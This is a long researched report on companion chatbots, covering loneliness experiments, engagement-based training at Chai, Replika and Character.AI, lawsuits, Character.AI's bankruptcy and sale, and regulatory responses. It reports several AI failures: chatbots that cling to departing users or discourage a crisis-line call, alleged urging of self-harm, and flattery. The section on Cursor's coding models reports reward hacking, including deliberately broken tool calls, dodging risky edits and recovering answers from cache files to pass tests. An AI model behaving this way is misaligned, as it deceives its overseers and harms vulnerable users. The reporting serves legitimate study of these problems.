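Companion chatbots make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In a 2023 experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after talking to the chatbot and by 7.1 after talking to another participant. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing raised loneliness by 4.9 points. Each group had only 37 to 58 people, but the results held when the researchers put back most of the participants they had excluded.

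Much of the relief from loneliness comes from the chatbot's warm manner. In a later experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, an assistant that offered no emotional responses reduced it by 2.1, and a bot limited to tasks such as converting units didn't reduce it at all. Whether people felt heard explained the difference better than how competent they thought the chatbot was. So a company that removed warmth to prevent attachment would probably also remove most of the comfort.

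The researchers also ran a week-long experiment in which 314 people talked to a companion every day and 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. Loneliness after a session was about 5 points lower on average than in the control group, although the difference was statistically significant on only four of the seven days.

That puts the control group at about 36, so people with a companion began each new session roughly as lonely as people without one. Both groups became less lonely over the week at similar rates. De Freitas and colleagues suggest this may be because the daily check-ins felt supportive. The chatbot's own effect seems to have worn off by the next day.

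Users can therefore get short-term relief from a chatbot and still come to rely on it over the longer term. A woman who feels lonely every evening can feel better after each conversation, be just as lonely the following evening, and come back because the last conversation helped. A survey straight after the chat would show a benefit that a survey a month later might not. Her daily visits would also look the same in the company's log whether the chatbot was helping her through a bad month or replacing friends she might otherwise have called. In its review of earlier research on companion chatbots, *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes users like her as "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness and more problematic use at the same time.

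Relief that fades overnight isn't a fault in itself, since the comfort of an hour with a friend may fade too. The experiments didn't follow up with the people who had talked to a human, so we don't know whether their relief lasted. De Freitas and colleagues also found that people who sent more messages felt slightly more relief, by about 0.8 points for every ten messages. The heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT trial did worse, but the two findings are compatible because the first concerns a 15-minute session and the second a month of voluntary use. Neither study randomised how much people used the AI.

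Other studies also give reasons to doubt that companion chatbots generally isolate their users. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to growing attachment, cites two observational studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion or play word games every day for three weeks. They found no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. A trial of this size could miss a modest effect and could easily miss a large effect on a few people.

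Four weeks after that trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Three weeks of daily use can evidently create a habit without any relationship. A high return rate on a companion app may therefore reflect routine more than attachment, and the company would need to ask its users which it is.

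### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study that trained a model on engagement and then measured whether its users came to rely on it. Neither Chai nor Meta published any measure of attachment alongside its engagement results. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment, but they set the chatbot's warmth themselves rather than letting a reward determine it. The goodbye experiments used replies copied from existing apps that were meant to keep users in the conversation.

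A company could fill the gap with tools it already has. It would train one copy of a model on whether users keep talking and another on ratings of helpfulness, and leave a third unchanged. New users would get one of the three at random and use it as much as they liked. After several months, the company would compare the groups on separation distress, contact with other people and loneliness, measured at a random time of day instead of right after a chat. It could then pay some users to cut down for three weeks, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media, and see who found that hard.

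The number of people needed is modest. To detect a difference as large as the one Kirk and colleagues found between relationship-seeking and cold versions, about 4 percentage points around a rate of 23%, a rule of thumb gives

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.23 \times 0.77}{(1/23)^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

people in each group for an 80% chance of success. Detecting harm to the small minority of very heavy users would take many more, but Chai's short tests already ran to 20,000 sessions per group.

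Consent is a more serious obstacle. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and choose to take part. People who agree to such a study may differ from those most at risk. However, when companies A/B test versions of a chatbot that differ in warmth and in how they respond to a goodbye, they already assign users to those versions at random. They could ask users who consent a few questions about reliance without changing which version anyone gets.

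## Replika and Character.AI: what is documented and what is alleged

Replika and Character.AI are the companion apps that critics most often accuse of making people emotionally reliant for profit. Neither company has published as full an account of its training as Chai or Meta has. Meta's engineers, who built a competing product, called both companies' methods opaque. Public evidence neither shows nor rules out that either company rewarded its models for session length or return visits.

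The evidence falls into three grades. The best would be an engineer's description of a training signal, but only fragments of this exist. Product features are easier to document. A prize for logging in every day shows that a company wants people to return, but the company may train its model on something else. Lawsuits contain the boldest claims about engagement and harm, but plaintiffs write them to win, and the best-known one settled before trial.

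### Replika's origin and its votes

Replika began as a memorial to Roman Mazurenko, who died in a road accident in Moscow in 2015. His friend Eugenia Kuyda, who ran a chatbot company called Luka, trained a chatbot on his text messages and let other people talk to it. Many of them used it to talk about themselves. Luka released Replika in 2017 as a companion that gets to know its user.

Basic conversation with Replika is free. In early 2023, a subscription cost about $70 a year and unlocked more features, including a romantic relationship. Luka, the company that makes Replika, therefore makes its money from people who keep subscribing, and a user who thinks of Replika as her partner is unlikely to cancel. This gives Luka a motive to encourage attachment, but it doesn't show that Luka trained Replika to do so.

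In talks and posts from around 2020 and 2021, Luka's engineers described ranking candidate replies with a model trained on explicit ratings, which users gave by voting messages up or down. This is best-of-N selection, as at Chai, but the model was trained on votes rather than on whether the conversation continued. The engineers also described tracking the share of upvoted messages as a measure of quality. Luka has changed its language models since then.

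The British trial of warm and cold chatbots suggests that Replika's users might have voted for affectionate messages. If they did, Luka could have trained Replika to encourage attachment without looking at how often users returned.

In a 2024 TED talk, Kuyda warned that AI companions designed to maximise engagement could be very dangerous and argued that developers should design them for human flourishing instead. She was stating a principle and had a product to defend, and she did not publish a measure of flourishing that Luka trains on.

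Replika's features encourage frequent use more plainly. Users earn experience points by chatting and receive virtual currency for logging in each day, which they can spend on clothes and furniture for their companion. These prizes go to the user and are not training rewards for the model. They can strengthen a user's habit of returning even if the answers never improve. If Luka compared two versions of the model by return visits, both groups of users would get the same prizes, so the prizes alone would not favour either version. But they would make Replika's overall return rate a poor measure of how much people value its conversation. In the goodbye study, Replika also sometimes tried to stop users from leaving.

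### The end of erotic role-play in February 2023

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Within days, Replika companions worldwide stopped engaging in sexual conversation, even with subscribers who had paid for a romantic partner. Kuyda told users that Luka had added safety measures and filters.

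Many users reacted as if someone had died or left them. They wrote that their companions had turned cold or lost their personalities, and moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka let people who had signed up before February go back to the earlier version. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

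Julian De Freitas, who led the goodbye study, examined the episode with other colleagues in a 2024 working paper. They found that users who felt the update had replaced their companion with a different one were more likely to mourn the old companion and to value the new version less. Further experiments had similar results. Users of companion apps also reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend. These users are self-selected, and people who post on a Replika forum are more attached to the app than most.

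Linnea Laestadius and colleagues had documented reliance on Replika before the update by analysing 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 about the app and mental health. Some users felt that their companion had its own needs and that they had to look after it. Someone in that position might open the app out of guilt, and the visit would count as a success in a retention figure. Other research found benefits. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 3% credited the app with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but even a few such cases matter to any judgment about removing the app's warmth.

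The February update is better evidence of emotional reliance than a survey of satisfied users would be, because it shows how users reacted when Luka removed a feature. It doesn't show where the reliance came from, since a chatbot that is affectionate every night could produce it whether its developers trained it on votes, on returns or only on romantic fiction. The episode also shows why a company can't end the reliance it has created just by removing a feature. The removal caused distress, and Luka then restored the feature to the users who were probably most attached.

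### Italy's fine and the American complaint

The Italian authority announced in May 2025 that it had fined Luka 5 million euros. It found that as of February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, that its privacy notice was inadequate, and that it had no system for checking age, although Luka said it excluded minors. The authority did not find that Luka had trained Replika to maximise engagement, though press coverage often mentions the fine alongside worries about dependence. It also opened a separate inquiry into how Luka handled personal data in developing and training the language model, which could reveal part of the training process.

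In January 2025 three American groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Replika. They alleged that its developer, Luka, used deceptive advertising to attract vulnerable people and designed its companions to foster emotional dependence. Anyone can send the FTC a complaint, so a complaint carries no more authority than the evidence in it. The allegations about advertising are easier to check than those about design, because the advertisements are public and the training records are not.

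State officials have mostly worried about sexual content. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to a dozen companies and apps, including Luka, Replika and Chai, about reports of chatbots having sexually inappropriate conversations with children, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025). A month later, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's maker but not Luka, to explain how they run their companion chatbots and make money from user engagement.

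### Swipes, stars and two hours a day on Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model that the company declined to release. They left and founded Character Technologies in 2021. This De Freitas is not the researcher who led the goodbye study. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Users can talk to characters that other people have written, or write their own.

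The app went from generating 300 messages a second to more than 30,000 in 18 months, according to ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second*. At that rate, it would generate about 2.6 billion messages in a full day.

The interface gives a company almost everything it needs for an engagement reward. A user who dislikes a reply can swipe sideways for others, and in the app's early years she could also rate a reply from one to four stars. Swiping shows the company which version she went on to answer, which regeneration alone does not. If she reads four versions and replies to the fourth, the log contains three comparisons, each won by the fourth. In *Building and Aligning LLM using User Data and RL*, binghe2727 describes this kind of choice as a training signal for chat models in general.

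The comparisons are also biased. People usually stop swiping when they reach an acceptable version, so the winner tends to be the last one they saw. They never see the next version, and the log contains no ranking of the three they passed over.

Character.AI has disclosed little about which user signals, if any, it trained on. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) summarises a company post about Kaiju, Character.AI's family of in-house language models, and mentions reinforcement learning based on user feedback. It doesn't identify the feedback, which could be star ratings, swipes or whether people kept talking. *Character.AI*, lin-guanguo's personal notes on the company, lists star ratings and users' edits to messages as the learning signal, but also calls the company's technical disclosure minimal. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* describes Kaiju as designed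 for engaging conversation. Together, these sources make it likely that users' reactions of some kind influenced training, but they don't show that session length or return visits did.

The best usage figures for Character.AI come from the bankruptcy case. The chief executive, Colin Adams, said in a sworn declaration that the app had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it, according to *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026). Kentucky's lawsuit instead cites more than 20 million monthly users, and *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives 75 minutes a day.

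Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of an active user. The 120 minutes could be an average over everyone who opened the app on a given day, which excludes monthly users on days they don't open it. A few people who chat for eight hours can also raise the average well above typical use, as very long conversations did in Chai's data. Adams was also trying to sell the business, so he had a reason to choose a definition that made it look popular. But even at 75 minutes a day, people were spending more time on Character.AI than participants in the social media experiment cut from their daily use when paid to.

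### Sewell Setzer and the Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with Character.AI chatbots. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She argued that the conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and that the platform caused his breakdown and death (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*).

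Character.AI said it was heartbroken and announced new safety measures, including a notice after an hour of continuous use. Google said it had played no part in developing the product. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, finding them legally sufficient without deciding whether they were true. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled the case, and Character.AI settled several other families' suits at about the same time.

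The settlement left the most relevant questions unanswered. A trial could have put on record how the company measured success, what its engineers trained the models to do, and whether anyone had noticed that some children couldn't stop using them. Settling isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and a company may pay to avoid a trial it expects to win.

Reporters have independently documented some of the product's behaviour. Soon after Garcia sued, journalists at Futurism found many characters devoted to suicide. Harrison Dupré recounts that one responded as if offended when the tester spoke of seeking help from humans, and discouraged her from contacting a crisis line. The reply resembles the clinging replies in the goodbye study, with much higher stakes. It shows at least a failure of moderation, but it is weak evidence about training, because users write the characters on Character.AI and a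 model that is good at staying in character will follow a harmful description.

### Closing open-ended chat to minors

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by late November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. The initial limit equalled the daily average that Adams later gave for active users.

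Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a statement in which the company called the ban "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than what its competitors were doing. The ban was costly because children were a large part of the audience, and few companies close their main feature to a group that uses it heavily. Character.AI limited engagement for this group, though it did so after lawsuits and a federal inquiry.

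Kentucky disputes how much the change achieved. Its complaint alleges that children could still get into open-ended chats by entering a false birth date, and that a replacement feature called Stories included romantic and violent scenarios. Character.AI says it has introduced age checks. An independent test with accounts posing as children could settle much of the disagreement about how well those checks work.

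### Kentucky's complaint and what the state unsealed

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026. It was the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

The complaint alleges that the characters "were designed to entice children in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". It cites characters from children's programmes such as *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*. This allegation concerns what the app offered and whom it attracted. A model trained only for accuracy could still appeal to children if it spoke as one of these characters.

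Kentucky also relies on Shazeer's interviews. In 2023 he called the product "really an experimental science" and said the plan was to build it and launch as fast as possible. The state treats these remarks as signs that the company knew about the risks and put growth first. The remarks suggest haste, but Shazeer was explaining why he had left a cautious large company for a start-up, and wanting to launch quickly is different from training a model to keep people talking.

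Kentucky first filed its complaint heavily redacted, then filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the unredacted version. In the newly public examples, which Kentucky dates to 2025, chatbots insulted a user's appearance, recommended starvation and encouraged self-harm. One user reported to the company's help centre in March 2025 that a chatbot had turned aggressive and urged suicide.

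These passages are the most serious in the case but the least informative about engagement. A reward for return visits would not obviously produce a chatbot that insults people and tells them to go away. More likely, the chatbot was playing a cruel character or taking up a theme the user had introduced, and the safety filters failed to stop it. A reward for continued conversation could still have contributed indirectly, by favouring dark or shocking replies if people answered them more often than bland ones. No published evidence shows whether this happened.

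Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment and has said that it prioritises users' safety. The company filed for bankruptcy five days after Kentucky filed the unredacted version.

### The death in Belgium

Chai is the app with the best-documented engagement training, and a death was linked to it before any of these lawsuits. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a father in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a Chai character named Eliza. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. According to his widow, who shared parts of the chats, the character's messages expressed jealousy of her and did not discourage his suicidal thoughts. She said he would still be alive without those conversations.

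Chai responded by adding a message that pointed users towards help when they discussed suicide. Thomas Rianlan, one of its co-founders, told *Vice* that it would be wrong to blame the makers of the underlying open model, and that Chai itself had done the work of making it "more emotional, fun and engaging". Nobody at Luka or Character.AI has described the aim of their training so directly.

That same month, Irvine and colleagues published the paper on rewarding replies and the absence of retries. The timing doesn't establish that the reward led to the death, because no public record shows which version of the system wrote Eliza's messages, or whether the reward model ranked the worst of them above safer candidates. The man was also in serious distress before he opened the app. His widow's account is evidence that the conversations made his condition worse. To connect the conversations to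 the reward, someone would have to generate the alternative replies again from the logs and score them with the reward model Chai was using at the time. Chai could have done this, and it would be a useful test after any such death.

### What heavy use did for the business

Character.AI ran out of money despite having more engagement than almost any other consumer app. On 12 October 2026, its maker filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware, which let it keep operating while it looked for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court filing, it cited high costs and potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators.

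Conversation was expensive for Character.AI because the company paid for computing every time a character replied. A social network can show the same video to a million people at little extra cost, but Character.AI had to generate each message for one person. The table combines figures on the case from Rijo and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

| Period | Computing, monthly average | Subscriptions, per month | Advertising, per month |
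|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million | $0.6 million (January) | None |
| 2025 | $10 million | Not given | $0.5 million (July) |
| January to August 2026 | $7.0 million | $2.8 million (August) | $2.5 million (August) |

The company halved its computing bill by moving to cheaper chips and adapting openly available models instead of building its own. It introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Even so, it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August.

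Suppose each extra hour of conversation brings in $a$ from advertising and costs $c$ in computing. If people chat for $\Delta H$ more hours without buying more subscriptions, profit changes by

$$\Delta \Pi = (a - c)\,\Delta H.$$

Dividing August's advertising revenue by the average monthly computing bill gives $a/c \approx 2.5/7.0 \approx 0.36$. Every dollar spent on longer conversations would bring back about 36 cents in advertising revenue. This estimate is rough, because part of the computing bill was for training, and an extra hour of conversation may cost less than an average one. But longer sessions would have had to lead to a lot of subscriptions to cover their cost.

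A reward for session length would therefore have hurt Character.AI's finances, whatever it did to users. A company in this position should prefer people who subscribe and chat a little. Chai avoided part of the problem by limiting how many messages free users could send each day. But computing is getting cheaper. If the cost of an hour fell by two thirds and advertising revenue held up, $a$ would exceed $c$, and every extra hour a lonely person spent chatting would be profitable.

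Heavy use doesn't explain the whole failure. Without its computing bill of about $7 million a month, Character.AI would still have lost $1 million to $2 million a month. It spent $19.7 million on salaries and benefits in the first eight months of 2026, and it also had legal costs. Many employees had left because they doubted the company would last. Google had rehired the founders in 2024, and Disney hired their successor as chief executive before the bankruptcy. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account its legal costs contributed to the failure, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

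Character.AI's bankruptcy may have more to do with the company itself than with AI companies in general, though Koebler sees it as an early sign of trouble for them all. Companion apps took in $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). People will evidently pay for companionship, but most of Character.AI's users used it for free.

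### The sale

At an auction on 1 December 2026, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the buyer of its app, brand and AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of it is cash. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Together, the two bids are about 5% of the company's $1 billion valuation by investors in 2023.

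The company had tried to keep the people behind Smirks and Pangs secret, but a judge made it name them. It identified the buyer's backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia oppose the sale of Character.AI users' data. They say the app has more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. Character.AI replies that it is not selling data to a data broker. It says the buyer will run the app and needs the chat histories so that people can continue with their characters, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not be transferred. The company can exclude only the minors it has identified, and Kentucky alleges that some children gave a false age.

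A buyer who continues the service also gets years of conversations, and probably swipes and ratings, from which it could build any of the rewards that Chai and Meta tested. The limits on minors do not bind the buyer either. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states object that Character.AI adopted these limits voluntarily and that a new owner could reverse them. Smirks and Pangs has committed to maintaining the app's safety and privacy standards, according to Character.AI.

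Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether the company had a right to the data. His concern is children's privacy, but such an inquiry could also establish what the models learned from users' behaviour. The people who know this are leaving, and the sale would transfer the records to a new owner. The sale hearing is on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

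## Ways to limit engagement rewards, in training and in law

Most limits on engagement rewards are voluntary, so companies can drop them at any time. Examples include Character.AI's limits on minors and Meta's decisions to cap its win rates and to use its models of user behaviour only for ranking candidate replies. California and New York have passed laws that will make some limits compulsory, but these laws mostly cover how chatbots treat children rather than how companies train the chatbots.

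### Filtering out emotional conversations

A company can keep training on replies and return visits but leave out the conversations where people are most likely to become reliant. A classifier labels each logged conversation, and the company removes the emotional ones before training the reward model. No developer appears to have published a test of such a filter, although OpenAI can already detect signs of emotional reliance in its users' conversations.

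According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.03% of ChatGPT messages show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Anything this rare is hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of all the others. The share of flagged messages that really show attachment is then

$$\frac{0.0003 \times 0.9}{0.0003 \times 0.9 + 0.9997 \times 0.01} \approx 2.6\%.$$

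Wrongly flagging ordinary conversations would be a serious problem if OpenAI contacted someone about every flag. It hardly matters for a training filter, because the company loses only 1% of its ordinary data. OpenAI can therefore make the classifier over-cautious so that it misses fewer of the conversations it is meant to catch.

The bigger weakness is that a model carries habits from one kind of conversation to another. If chats about recipes run longer when the chatbot ends with a teaser, the model will learn to write teasers, and it may use one on a lonely person. The filter also doesn't affect release decisions unless the company applies it to A/B tests too. That is harder with return visits, because someone who confides in the chatbot in the evening may come back in the morning for a recipe, so the company would have to exclude the person from the data and not just the conversation.

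### Asking users later

A chatbot company could also ask users whether a conversation was worth their time some days afterwards, when they know how the answers worked out. For its recommendations, YouTube similarly surveys a small share of viewers about videos they have watched and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The chatbot company could ask about one randomly chosen conversation from the previous week and use the survey answers to train a reward model.

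People who regret their time with a chatbot may be less willing to answer questions about it. If 70% of users are satisfied and 30% are not, but 10% of the satisfied users and 2% of the dissatisfied ones respond, the survey will show 92% satisfaction. Paying a random sample to respond, including people who have deleted the app, would reduce this bias. Delaying the survey doesn't help detect flattery that the user never recognizes. It would also miss someone who is glad of every conversation but has stopped calling her friends, so the company would need to ask about that separately.

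### Testing for reliance before release

In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models. The company counts a conversation as worrying if, for example, the user seems exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment, which would be about 1.2 million of 800 million users.

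The test contains more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to draw bad replies. A language model checks whether each reply breaks the company's policies on unhealthy dependence, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%.

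Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test, which showed a 95% drop in failures. They reviewed 507 replies to difficult conversations about reliance and judged that the October model gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. The different baselines don't explain the gap. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance when it launched, so GPT-4o should have been the easier model to beat.

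The clinicians may have seen harder conversations or applied stricter standards. They also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of replies across the mental health topics. The model may also have learned what the automated grader scores highly, since OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to teach its models and to track their performance.

Even a perfect score would measure only the chatbot's replies, not their effects on users. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good reply, a user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT encourages them to spend time with others, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A counsellor might ask the same question, but it also encourages the user to keep chatting, and Chai's continuation rule would reward it if they did.

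Small failure rates also add up over many messages. If a model fails on 2.4% of difficult messages and the failures are independent, someone who sends 20 such messages has a $1 - 0.976^{20} \approx 38\%$ chance of getting at least one bad reply. Real messages are mostly easier than those in the test, so the true chance is probably lower. But OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It reports over 95% reliability in long conversations about self-harm but gives no equivalent figure for reliance.

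A test like this restrains engagement rewards only if the developer doesn't release models that fail it. OpenAI committed to running the test but did not announce a pass mark. Without one, a product team could accept a slightly worse reliance score to get a higher return rate.

### Written rules and advertising pledges

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them, for instance by having another model grade replies against the rules. When OpenAI introduced the reliance test, it also updated its Model Spec, the public document containing its rules, to state explicitly that the model should support and respect users' relationships with other people.

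Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, plays the same role for its Claude models. It tells Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply supply it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

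This is a sensible distinction, but a company's logs don't record what people would endorse on reflection. Someone who relies on Claude for coding and someone who relies on it for companionship can have the same pattern of daily visits. Other training rewards can also work against written rules. OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025.

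A company can instead try to remove the motive for rewarding engagement. Anthropic announced on 4 February 2026 that Claude would stay free of advertising. BestMediaInfo's *Anthropic vows Claude will stay ad-free, takes aim at ad-led AI assistants* reports that Anthropic called advertising incentives incompatible with a genuinely helpful assistant and argued that they could lead a company to put engagement ahead of usefulness. Anthropic then ran Super Bowl commercials mocking chatbots that slip sponsored products into their advice. Sam Altman replied on X that OpenAI would never run ads that way and that advertising pays for people who can't afford a subscription, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*.

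Altman has a point about access, and Anthropic's pledge removes only one motive to increase engagement. Like Replika's maker, Anthropic still needs subscribers to renew. It also charges businesses by the amount of text its models process, so it earns more when they use the models more. The pledge does not cover which signals Anthropic may use to train Claude or choose between versions of it.

### Code that users keep

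User behaviour may be a better reward for coding assistants, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Tab feature in 2025 on whether users accepted its suggested edits. In 2026 it extended the approach to Composer, a model for larger programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version on its own benchmarks and releases it.

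In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and replies came 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no margins of error, and some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups may be due to the faster replies. Small gains like these may be enough, because the process can release several versions a day.

Jackson and colleagues also disclosed two cases of reward hacking. Composer acts in a user's project by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to issue a broken one on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Cursor didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written.

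Both habits let the model exchange a likely penalty for a zero. Suppose a good edit earns $a$, a bad one costs $b$, and the model's chance of success is $p$. Trying is worth $pa - (1-p)b$ on average, so the model does better by dodging whenever

$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, a model gets more reward on average by avoiding every task it is more likely to fail than complete. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting broken tool calls as failures. It noticed the second because the share of replies containing edits was falling steeply, and it adjusted the reward until that share was stable.

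Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. If the reward captures what users want, they write, raising it must improve the model. This argument is more plausible for code than for conversation. Bad code tends to crash, fail its tests or annoy a colleague, and someone deletes it. A person whose chatbot flatters him may never realize it. But bad code can also survive because nobody has read it, and a security flaw may remain in a project for years.

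Automatic tests also have loopholes. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model must rebuild a feature deleted from a program and is rewarded for passing the program's tests. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools, according to *Cursor's Composer 2.5 brings smarter, more reliable AI coding agents*, a news report on the release.

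The main advantage of coding is that user feedback and tests miss different problems. A user may keep code that looks right but fails a test, and a model may pass a test with a trick that annoys the user. Ratings and return visits were much less useful to OpenAI as checks on each other in April 2025, because flattery raised both. Advice about a quarrel with a friend has no equivalent of a coding test.

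### What the laws cover

California and New York have each passed two laws on the subject. The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation, and China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025.

| Law | Applies from | Protects | Regulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, manipulation ban | 2 February 2025 | Everyone | Manipulative techniques that cause significant harm |
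| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | Everyone | Disclosure and crisis response |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for known minors | Disclosure, crisis response and break reminders |
| China, December 2025 draft | Planned for 2026 | Everyone | Design goals, product features and training data |
| New York, S9051-B | 1 January 2027 | Minors | Product features and replies |
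| California, SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 for the main duties | Minors | Product features, replies and use of children's data |

New York's first law is the narrowest. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a companion app must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) also requires the company to tell users they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. A company could train its model purely on session length and still comply. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

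California came closer to regulating engagement in SB 243. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it, the bill required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from "providing rewards to a user at unpredictable intervals" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The rewards were treats for the user, such as a surprise gift, not training rewards. Such treats can be habit-forming in the way that slot machines are.

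The successive versions of the bill that CalMatters publishes show the clause struck out and replaced by a duty to tell users that a chatbot isn't human. The final act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has no limit on unpredictable rewards or on encouraging engagement. Its closest provision is a reminder, at least every three hours, for known minors to take a break. Trade groups including TechNet opposed the bill while it contained the clause, but this doesn't establish that they got it removed.

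SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, changed in a similar way in 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the June draft defined a sycophantic reply as one that validates the user for the "primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), instead requires companies to prevent flattery out of proportion to the context. An investigator can judge whether flattery is disproportionate from a transcript, without finding out what the company was optimising.

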